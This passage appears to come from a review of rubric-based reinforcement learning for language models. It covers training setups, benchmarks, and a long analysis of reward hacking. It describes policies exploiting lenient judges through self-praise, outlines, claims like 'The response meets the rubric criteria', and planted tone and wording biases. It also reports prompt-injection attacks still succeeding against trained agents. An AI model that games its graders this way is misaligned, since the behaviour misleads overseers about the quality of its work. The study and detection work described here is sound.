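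Imitating the reference solutions made the policy worse. The solutions were weak, but they still met more criteria than the starting model's plans. Goel and colleagues observed that the policy copied superficial habits, such as starting with the same first word, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. In RLCF, imitating a larger model also cut the Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6. But Zhang and colleagues found that imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers could beat training on rubrics written from the prompt alone. Whether imitation helps seems to depend on how good the answers are and how much the starting model already knows.

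### Web applications

Companies have also begun to train their own models this way. Goel and colleagues mention that in 2025 the team behind Kimi, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's family of models, used rubrics drawn from source documents to train for writing. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Inclusion AI, part of the Chinese technology group Ant Group, applied the method to the company's 124-billion-parameter model, Ling-3.0-Flash.

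The task is to write a complete interactive web application from a user's request. A language model first expands the request and settles ambiguous points, then turns it into criteria following human-written rules. The criteria cover both the page as it loads and what happens after a user clicks something or fills in a form. The policy sees the expanded request, and every criterion must follow from it, so the policy never loses points for a requirement that could not be inferred from its prompt.

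The judge scores only the finished application, not the steps that led to it. It works mainly from the source code and infers how the application would behave. An application earns 0 if its answer is malformed or its code is faulty, and 0.1 if it would fail when run. Any other application earns between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many criteria it misses and how serious the misses are.

Jin and colleagues first trained the model to imitate good examples and then applied several versions of GRPO. The table gives the average pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive applications, over eight runs:

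| Training | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.05 |
| After imitation | 26.85 |
| GRPO, reward only for meeting every criterion | 27.00 |
| GRPO, partial credit | 33.00 |
| GRPO, partial credit and extra weight on faulty code | 41.25 |

Training with the all-or-nothing reward barely improved the model. After imitation training, the model passed only about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks, so many groups of sampled applications probably contained no success to reinforce. Training with partial credit added 6 points.

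Putting extra weight on faulty code improved results more than partial credit did. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a broken button and a working menu in the same program get the same push. Here the judge also identifies the code responsible for each missed criterion. If an application scored below its group's average, that code gets three times the usual downward push and related code gets one and a half times. If it scored above average, the faulty code keeps its normal weight and everything else gets a 20% stronger upward push. When Jin and colleagues instead pushed down faulty code in every application, the pass rate was only 37.00%.

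Pass rates rose in five of MiniAppBench's six subject areas but fell from 31.58% to 24.14% in the sixth, tools. Three of the researchers had also worked on MiniAppBench, so their training tasks may resemble it. The score on ArtifactsBench, which a different team made, rose from 71.71 to 76.19. That gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the skill transfers.

### Safe use of tools

An *agent*, a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, can do harm before it gives any answer, for example by deleting files that the user needed. A rubric that covers only the last message would miss this. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole sequence of steps on whether the agent chose safe tools, gave them safe inputs, ended with a safe reply and helped with legitimate requests.

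GPT-5.1 wrote the 2,353 training tasks and a rubric for each, using tools from existing benchmarks and datasets. Of these tasks, 2,000 are harmful requests and only 118 are harmless ones. Many criteria come from templates, such as a requirement that the agent call a particular tool. A program checks every criterion except whether the reply is a refusal, which a judge model decides. RUBAS is therefore less affected by a judge's mistakes than the systems above, but it relies heavily on GPT-5.1 to write good criteria.

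Loye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on conversations of up to four turns. They compared the rubrics with a simple rule that checks only whether the agent refused and which tools it called, and with a guard model that marks each conversation safe or unsafe. The risk score is the average across four existing safety benchmarks, one of which several of the same researchers created, and a lower score is better. The last two columns show accuracy on a separate test of function calling.

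| Model | Risk before | Risk, rule | Risk, guard model | Risk, RUBAS | Function calls before | Function calls, RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 15.9 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | failed | failed | 28.2 | 68.4 | 71.0 |

"Failed" means the trained model produced repetitive text or stopped calling tools. A model could also lower its risk score by refusing everything, so the function-calling test is an important check. Both Qwen models lost a few points on it. On Qwen3-14B, the rubrics beat the simple rule by only 1.6 points of risk, so the evidence for them comes mostly from Qwen3-8B and from the stability of GLM-4.7-Flash.

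The trained models also remained vulnerable to malicious instructions placed directly in the prompt, a weakness the averages don't show. These attacks succeeded against Qwen3-14B in 78.0% of cases, down from 99.0%, and their success rate against GLM-4.7-Flash did not fall.

Loye and colleagues then removed one part of the rubric at a time. The safety score (100 minus the risk) fell by 12 points without the criteria on the final reply and by 5.7 points without those on tool choice. Removing the criteria on tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered function-calling accuracy by 3.8, so those criteria mainly keep the agent useful. Letting GPT-5.1 choose the weight of each part for every task did no better than using fixed weights. Weights also made little difference in RaR.

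### Replicating research

The longest tasks are in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026), which describes an agent called Faraday. Faraday receives a published paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a share of one GPU to reproduce the figure, usually by running a smaller version of the experiment. Its policy is Qwen3.6-27B, which directs a much larger coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5.

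Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's claims more than details such as the range of an axis. The rubric covers the figure, the claim it supports, the experiment behind it, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty. The judge, another copy of Codex, has the original figure, the agent's code and a full record of the agent's work, and can rerun the code. The score therefore depends on the steps as well as the final product, so an agent that draws the right curve without running the experiment should lose points.

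Judging at this depth takes a lot of agent time. Each training step has 80 attempts, and Falck and colleagues average three judgments of each to reduce noise. At up to ten minutes per judgment, that is as much as 40 hours per step. The judge also divides each attempt's credit among its turns, keeping the total the same, so a turn that decided the outcome changes the policy more than a routine one.

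Falck and colleagues report that Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and 60% of tasks that apply AI to other sciences. Faraday trained on the machine-learning tasks, so the 60% is the fairer figure. On the unfamiliar science tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above that of Codex working alone. Rewriting Codex's instructions through 24 rounds of automatic revision barely narrowed the gap.

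The rubric judge that supplied the training reward also decided these comparisons. Human experts looked at 41 of Faraday's attempts and preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them, but Falck and colleagues had picked attempts on which the judge strongly favored Faraday. They say the result doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

In a separate study, the judge's rankings agreed only weakly with people's, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Two people agreed at 0.30, so people also find the task hard to judge. The study used tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed most, which may have lowered both figures. The judge agreed with itself at 0.66. This consistency is useful for GRPO, but it doesn't show that the judge's rankings are correct.

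### Tests that no rubric defines

Tests that check answers against a key or with a program avoid the doubts about model judges. RaR's science policies were tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on a judge's score given without a rubric, a much smaller gain than on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues ran the test ten times and shuffled the answer options, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of wording or order.

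The science prompts, however, were chosen to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects, and many of the essential criteria state the correct result, such as that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. The policy may have gained mainly from being rewarded for correct conclusions, as it would be with a verifiable reward. Still, the criteria about explanations didn't prevent the gain.

The fifth benchmark in the RLCF study, IFEval, consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of words. The model followed every instruction on 72.5% of prompts before training and 72.6% after. Under a looser check, which tidies the text first, the share rose from 75.0% to 77.3%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise, so the claim of a gain on all five benchmarks is weakest here.

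But the other training methods lowered the strict score to between 64.1% and 70.2%. Skywork, which did so well on AlpacaEval, lowered it to 68.0%. Checklists at least preserved an ability that the preference models weakened, perhaps because many checklist items are about format and length.

Jin and colleagues looked for effects outside web development by testing their model before and after reinforcement learning on five unrelated benchmarks:

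| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 25.80 | 28.00 |
| Multi-IF | Following instructions over several turns | 74.30 | 75.95 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 49.20 | 51.40 |
| AA-Omniscience | Reliability of factual knowledge | 18.67 | 20.50 |
| AIME-26 | School competition mathematics | 82.14 | 82.40 |

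All five scores rose, by between 0.26 and 2.2 points. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign of transferable skills, but the results have no error bars, and gains this small could be due to chance. The results are better evidence that training on web applications did not damage the model's other abilities, a common risk of specialised training.

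## How policies exploit the judge's mistakes

A judge model supplied the reward in nearly all of these training runs, and judge models make mistakes. The more dangerous mistake is crediting a criterion that the answer does not meet. If the judge makes the same error on all sixteen answers to a prompt, the error cancels out in GRPO. If only answers with a certain phrasing trigger the error, those answers get a higher advantage, so the phrasing becomes more common and can become habitual over hundreds of training steps.

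### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same answers twice with the same rubrics. The *training score* comes from the judge that supplies the reward, and the *reference score* comes from three stronger models that take no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Both scores use the same prompts, criteria, weights and formula, so any gap between them comes from the judges' verdicts.

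They first tested candidates for the training judge on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table compares each candidate with the majority verdict of the three stronger models. The figures are percentages of all verdicts:

| Judge | Agrees, medicine | Agrees, science | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly rejects, science |
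|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The weakest judges are mostly too lenient. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited more than a third of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 1%. Goel and colleagues trained on research plans with a judge from the same model family. GPT-4o-mini, the main judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrongly credited one science criterion in five.

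That figure understates the problem because it counts all verdicts, including the many criteria that the judge rightly rejected. Before training, the policy's reference score in science was about 0.30. At that level, roughly two in five of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met would be wrongly credited.

The three stronger models can be wrong too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared their verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and about 3,200 in science. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

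GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so the experts' verdicts don't show that the reference models are better judges than it is. GPT-4o-mini also looks less bad when its verdicts are compared with the experts' than with the other models', perhaps partly because strong models share habits. But the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy that had adapted to a judge over hundreds of training steps.

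### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones. With each judge, they did one training run on about 12,500 medical prompts and another on about 19,800 science prompts. The four runs otherwise used the same settings.

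A rising training score can reflect better answers, more judge errors or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just gained. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and they found the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this newly credited weight that all three reference judges reject:

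$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, $N_t$ is the set of criteria that the training judge newly credits at check $t$ across all test prompts, and $R_t$ is the subset of $N_t$ that all three reference judges reject.

Suppose that at step 100 the training judge credits an acidosis answer with the formula and the patient's values. At step 125, it also credits the safe dose (5 points), the reason for a partial correction (4), the written calculation (3) and the remark about severe acidosis (2), so the newly credited weight is 14. If all three reference judges reject only the reason for a partial correction, the exploitation rate for this prompt is 4/14, or 29%. The rate stays at 29% if two of them also reject the calculation, because the third accepts it, but rises to 7/14, or 50%, if all three reject it.

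| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that no reference judge accepted. With the strong judge, this share showed no upward trend. With the weak judge in medicine, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, although they reached higher reference scores than the 7-billion-parameter policy.

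Some of the strong judge's 15–28% may be the reference judges' mistakes, because the three models' unanimous verdicts matched the experts' no better than their individual ones did (80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science). Mahmoud and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, which would be true if the models were always right when they agreed. Chance also adds to the count of new credits, because the policy writes a new answer at each check and may lose a criterion and later regain it. Neither problem easily explains the steady rise under the weak judge.

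The policy did improve under the weak judge for a while. Its reference score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while its training score kept rising. HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, showed the same pattern:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
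| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy trained with the weak judge lost 25% of its gain after step 200, but the loss calculated from these scores is 19%. The policy still finished well above its starting point, so a weak judge can be useful if the developer stops training in time. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so a repeat might peak at a different step, though the two judges differed in the same way in medicine and science.

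### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the judges' explanations, and wrote a sentence about why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three kinds. The examples here apply the definitions to the acidosis rubric:

| Kind of error | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0 | The criterion asks for about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The answer gives the dose but no time. |
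| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6 | The criterion asks why the first correction is only partial. The answer recommends a small dose and a new blood test, and the judge infers the reason. |
| Loose matching | 29.4 | The criterion asks the answer to note that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis. The answer only discusses acidosis in general. |

Almost all the errors of the first kind involve a criterion that has two required parts when the answer meets only one. The judge's instructions already told it to credit a criterion only if every part was met, so good instructions don't reliably prevent the error. Rubric writers can do more by testing one thing per criterion. The PRBench criterion that gives 10 points for four steps together would be easy to exploit in training, since a policy could earn all 10 from one lenient verdict.

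Splitting criteria would help less with the other two kinds of mistake. In about half of the cases of unstated content, the main claim is present but a required reason or qualification is missing. In most cases of loose matching, the answer is merely on the right topic. A policy can produce such answers without knowing the fact the criterion is about.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric judging itself and not from one model's weaknesses. Their method may exaggerate the similarity, though, because they told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter, describe only the logical structure of each failure, and start every sentence with "The verifier failed because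 it". These instructions would largely remove any differences between medical and chemical mistakes.

### A signal for when to stop

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every answer, so Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no judge. They call it the *self-internalization gap*, and it is based on the policy's own probabilities.

At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and how probable it finds the same answer when it sees only the prompt. The gap is the average difference:

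$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{i,j} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $n$ is 300, $K$ is 10, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is $\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.50$, or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean that showing the policy the rubric made no difference to these answers.

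The gap can show when the policy is exploiting the judge because the policy can already write a good answer when it sees the criteria. Before any training, its medical answers with the rubric in view had a reference score of 0.75. In the run with the weak judge, its ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. As the policy learns what the rubrics ask for, its ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes with the rubric, and the gap narrows. If it starts to learn phrasing that only fools the judge, the gap stalls or widens.

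In all four runs, the gap followed the reference score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was narrowest within 100 steps of the highest reference score. The training score was highest at or near the end of every run, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop early. The growth in answer length during training doesn't explain the narrowing, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stalled.

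Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the narrowest gap lost at most 0.13% of the best reference score, while stopping at the highest training score lost 0.45–1.81%. The benefit is modest because the reference score mostly levelled off rather than collapsing. The method could help more in a run where quality falls sharply, but it needs a rubric for each test prompt and cannot detect anything the rubrics leave out.

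### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, researchers don't know beforehand which mistakes the judge will make, so they cannot say exactly when the policy finds one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding the mistake themselves. Their training setup, CHERRL, has two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against the rubric in the normal way, which gives the *clean* score. The other checks only whether the answer has a particular feature that has nothing to do with quality. The reward is

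$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and the bonus $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable requirements, and on HealthBench, with one of four biases in each run. The *lexical* bias rewards particular wording, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free". The *tone* bias rewards polite or reassuring closing phrases, the *format* bias rewards a fixed three-part structure, and the *self-praise* bias rewards remarks about how good the answer is.

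They define hacking as starting when the reward has risen clearly above the clean score and the planted feature has also become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often as the *onset*.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The last column shows the trained policy's score, in percent, on a benchmark close to its training task. VerInstruct runs were scored on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and medical runs on HealthBench.

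| Training task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
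| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Without a planted bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4% and the IFBench score from 31.7% to 33.3%. Every planted bias reduced that gain. Self-praise appeared last and lowered the scores most, to well below their starting points on both benchmarks.

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the timing with an *odds ratio*, which compares how common the feature is in good and bad answers early in training. They count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If a share $p$ of the successful answers and a share $q$ of the others have the planted feature, the ratio is

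$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,/\,(1-p)}{q\,/\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 32 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain it, the odds are 32 to 68, or 0.47, and the odds ratio is 0.53. When GRPO reinforces successful answers, it would then also make self-praise less common, and the bonus would have to overcome this effect. The bonus would not face this effect for a feature with an odds ratio near 1.

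The order of the onsets within each task fits this explanation, but with only three runs per task, both orders would match by chance about once in 36 times. Wang, Hao and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus and concluded that features with lower odds ratios always took longer to emerge. Two of their comparisons contradict this. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) but emerged earlier (step 133 against step 316). With a bonus of 1.0, the same two biases had odds ratios of 0.87 and 0.95 and emerged at steps 70 and 262. The odds ratio may predict the order within a task but not across tasks.

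Wang, Hao and colleagues use rarity to explain why the policy did not exploit the judge's bias in two runs, one with a tone bias on VerInstruct and one with a format bias on HealthBench. Polite closing phrases are rare in answers to precise instructions, and rigid structures are rare in medical advice. The researchers expect that the policy would find these biases with much longer training, but they did not test this.

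Once the policy found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. The share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40 points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained model directly for each feature. It produced the right words every time, a suitable tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the three-part format in only 66%. The format bias spread at about the same speed whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0, so how hard a feature is to produce seems to limit the speed more than the size of the reward does.

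CHERRL makes hacking easier to observe than it is in practice. Its bonus of 0.5 is large relative to the clean score, which runs from 0 to 1, and does not depend on any criterion. An ordinary judge error concerns a particular criterion and may appear or disappear with small changes in wording. All the runs also used one small policy. The onsets of hacking show which kinds of bias a policy finds sooner, but they are weak evidence of how soon a policy would find a real judge's weaknesses.

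### Finding the onset from training logs

When researchers know at which step hacking began, they can test methods for detecting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads samples from the training log, including the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores. It isn't shown the clean score or which bias is present. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, counts how often this behavior appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began.

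The agent found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps, including 82 for the format bias, which spread gradually and had no sharp onset. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found hacking in every run, but its total error was between 198 and 420 steps, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor, which judged answers from individual steps without comparing them over time, missed three of the six runs. Giving it the scores didn't help. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless unless it is compared with earlier answers that ended differently.

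The agent was better at timing the hacking than at diagnosing it. In the run with the tone bias, it was only seven steps late but described the problem as padding with commentary. Every run in the test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the bias would have been a natural way to test this.

### Answers that praise themselves

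Researchers have also seen self-praise in training runs where nobody deliberately introduced it. Mahmoud and colleagues report that He and colleagues, in *AdvancedIF*, found policies adding long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues list self-praise, length bias and flattery among the problems reported in earlier work, citing *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) as one source.

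Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs that covered only a few skills, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and its reward rose sharply without real improvement. The researchers examined the answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a separate rubric to catch them. Later in training, an answer that fails such a check can lose its reward on all other criteria. They report that this made longer training possible. But a rubric built from past tricks protects only against similar ones, and it works only if the judge can detect them.

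Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how extreme self-praise can become. They prepared small models for reinforcement learning in two ways. One model imitated complete answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the next-token probabilities of the larger model, which again saw the rubric. Both then trained with GRPO on science rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

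After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of answers from the model that had imitated complete answers and 1.7% from the other model. One prompt asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The flagged answer described a derivation without giving one, included a claim that it was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to the other model's answer, which contained actual formulas.

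The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second model's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. The second model's small drop is less reassuring than it looks, because the judge regraded only flagged answers and that model had very few. The size of the first model's drop is also uncertain, because in the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with similar instructions and still gave 0.815 on science to a 7-billion-parameter model prepared by imitation, compared with 0.829 for one prepared the other way.

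The original judge's leniency also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the first model's groups of eight answers, every answer got full marks on the rubric, so the rubric there could no longer push the policy back toward answers with real content.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy learned self-praise from the answers it was trained to imitate. They had told the larger model that wrote those answers to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but some of its answers may have claimed to be complete. A policy that copied these claims would praise itself often from the start of reinforcement learning, so GRPO would have many examples to reinforce. In CHERRL, the policy had no such imitation training and took more than 450 steps to adopt self-praise, even with a bonus for it.

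The problem persisted in another run, where the larger model was no longer told to maximise the score and was asked only for a complete answer that used the rubric. The policy that imitated these answers learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the effects on performance, but explained neither. The judge gave this answer 30 points out of 30. An outline like this names every topic in the rubric, which is enough for a judge that matches loosely. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers as outlines, though it could also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

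## How policies satisfy a rubric and still answer worse

Even a judge that never made a mistake could reward bad answers, because it credits only what the rubric lists. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers that mention this earn all 9 points. Both explain that calcium carbonate forms, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which the user didn't ask about.

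Rezaei and colleagues count the detail about acid as a fault the rubric doesn't penalize and the remark about specificity as a merit it doesn't reward. But the remark is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. This rubric doesn't penalize false claims, so a policy that regularly added them would lose no reward.

An *incomplete rubric* like this one omits something that matters to the quality of the answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes omission from vagueness. In its example of omission, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia, and it still gets full reward because the rubric checks only the capital. In its example of vagueness, the rubric asks for a definition of convergence without stating it, so a wrong definition passes. A more careful judge might catch the wrong definition, but no judge that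 keeps to the rubric can take points off for placing Paris in Asia.

### How far a missing criterion can distort an update

Rezaei and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that missing criteria cause in a single training update. Suppose the true quality of an answer $o$ to a given prompt is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria, and the rubric lists only some of them. Let $R(o)$ be the weighted sum over the listed criteria and $M(o)$ the weighted sum over the missing ones. The true reward is then $U(o) = R(o) + M(o)$, but training uses only $R(o)$.

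Reinforcement learning moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction given by the average of reward times $s(o)$, where

$$s(o) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$$

is the direction that makes answer $o$ more probable. Statisticians call $s$ the *score function*, though it has nothing to do with rubric scores. The true update minus the actual one is

$$g_U - g_R = \mathbb{E}[s(o)\,U(o)] - \mathbb{E}[s(o)\,R(o)] = \mathbb{E}[s(o)\,M(o)]$$

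Averaged over the policy's own answers, $s(o)$ is zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and the policy cannot make every answer more likely at once. Subtracting the mean $\bar M$ from $M(o)$ therefore changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|g_U - g_R\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}[s(o)\,(M(o)-\bar M)]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s(o)\|^2}\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var} M(o)}$$

If $W$ is the total size of the missing weights, ignoring their signs, then $M(o)$ cannot vary over a range wider than $W$, and its standard deviation cannot exceed $W$. So

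$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le W\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s(o)\|^2}$$

The error is at most the total missing weight times the root mean square size of the score function. This bound could be halved, because the standard deviation of a quantity confined to a range is at most half the range.

Suppose the limewater rubric lacks only a 3-point penalty for digressions, so $W = 3$. If half the policy's answers digress, $M$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the update may have a large error. If all or none of them digress, $M$ is constant and the omission causes no error at that step, although the limit is the same in each case.

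The proof assumes that the judge applies the listed criteria correctly, so it doesn't cover the judge errors described in the previous section. It also assumes that every listed criterion belongs on the list and has the right weight, which excludes cases like the criterion about "immulcifiers". It covers only one update, but small errors in the same direction can add up over hundreds. It uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO divides by the spread within the group. If all sixteen answers earn 9 out of 9, the policy learns nothing from the listed criteria, and only the missing ones could have been used to rank the answers.

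Rezaei and colleagues use the result to argue for adding criteria, since each addition reduces $W$. But lowering this limit on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the limewater rubric omits both a 3-point reward for warning about sulfur dioxide and a 3-point penalty for digressions, and that long answers tend to include both the warning and a digression. The two omissions roughly cancel. Adding only the reward would cut $W$ from 6 to 3 but give the policy a new incentive to write long answers. The effect of adding a criterion therefore depends on which others are missing, and in practice the missing ones are mostly penalties.

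### Better rubric scores, worse ratings

The clearest measurements come from the second half of the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which compared the final answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three reference models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

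One panel of judges had the rubric and the other did not. On 432 prompts, each panel picked a clear winner by majority vote. On 304 of those (70%), the panel with the rubric chose the trained model and the panel without it chose the untrained one. The reverse happened on eight prompts.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change when the same policy answered HealthBench prompts instead:

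| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness was the only quality that clearly improved. All three judges agreed on the direction of the other large changes. Each judge preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

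A stronger training judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in science with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in only 37.6% of comparisons.

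### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that the rubrics paid for adding things and hardly ever for leaving things out. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, from the rubrics for 500 prompts, by what each one asks the judge to check. *Presence* criteria reward an answer for containing something, and *absence* criteria penalise errors or unwanted content. The examples are paraphrased:

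| Kind of criterion | Example | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: specific fact | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
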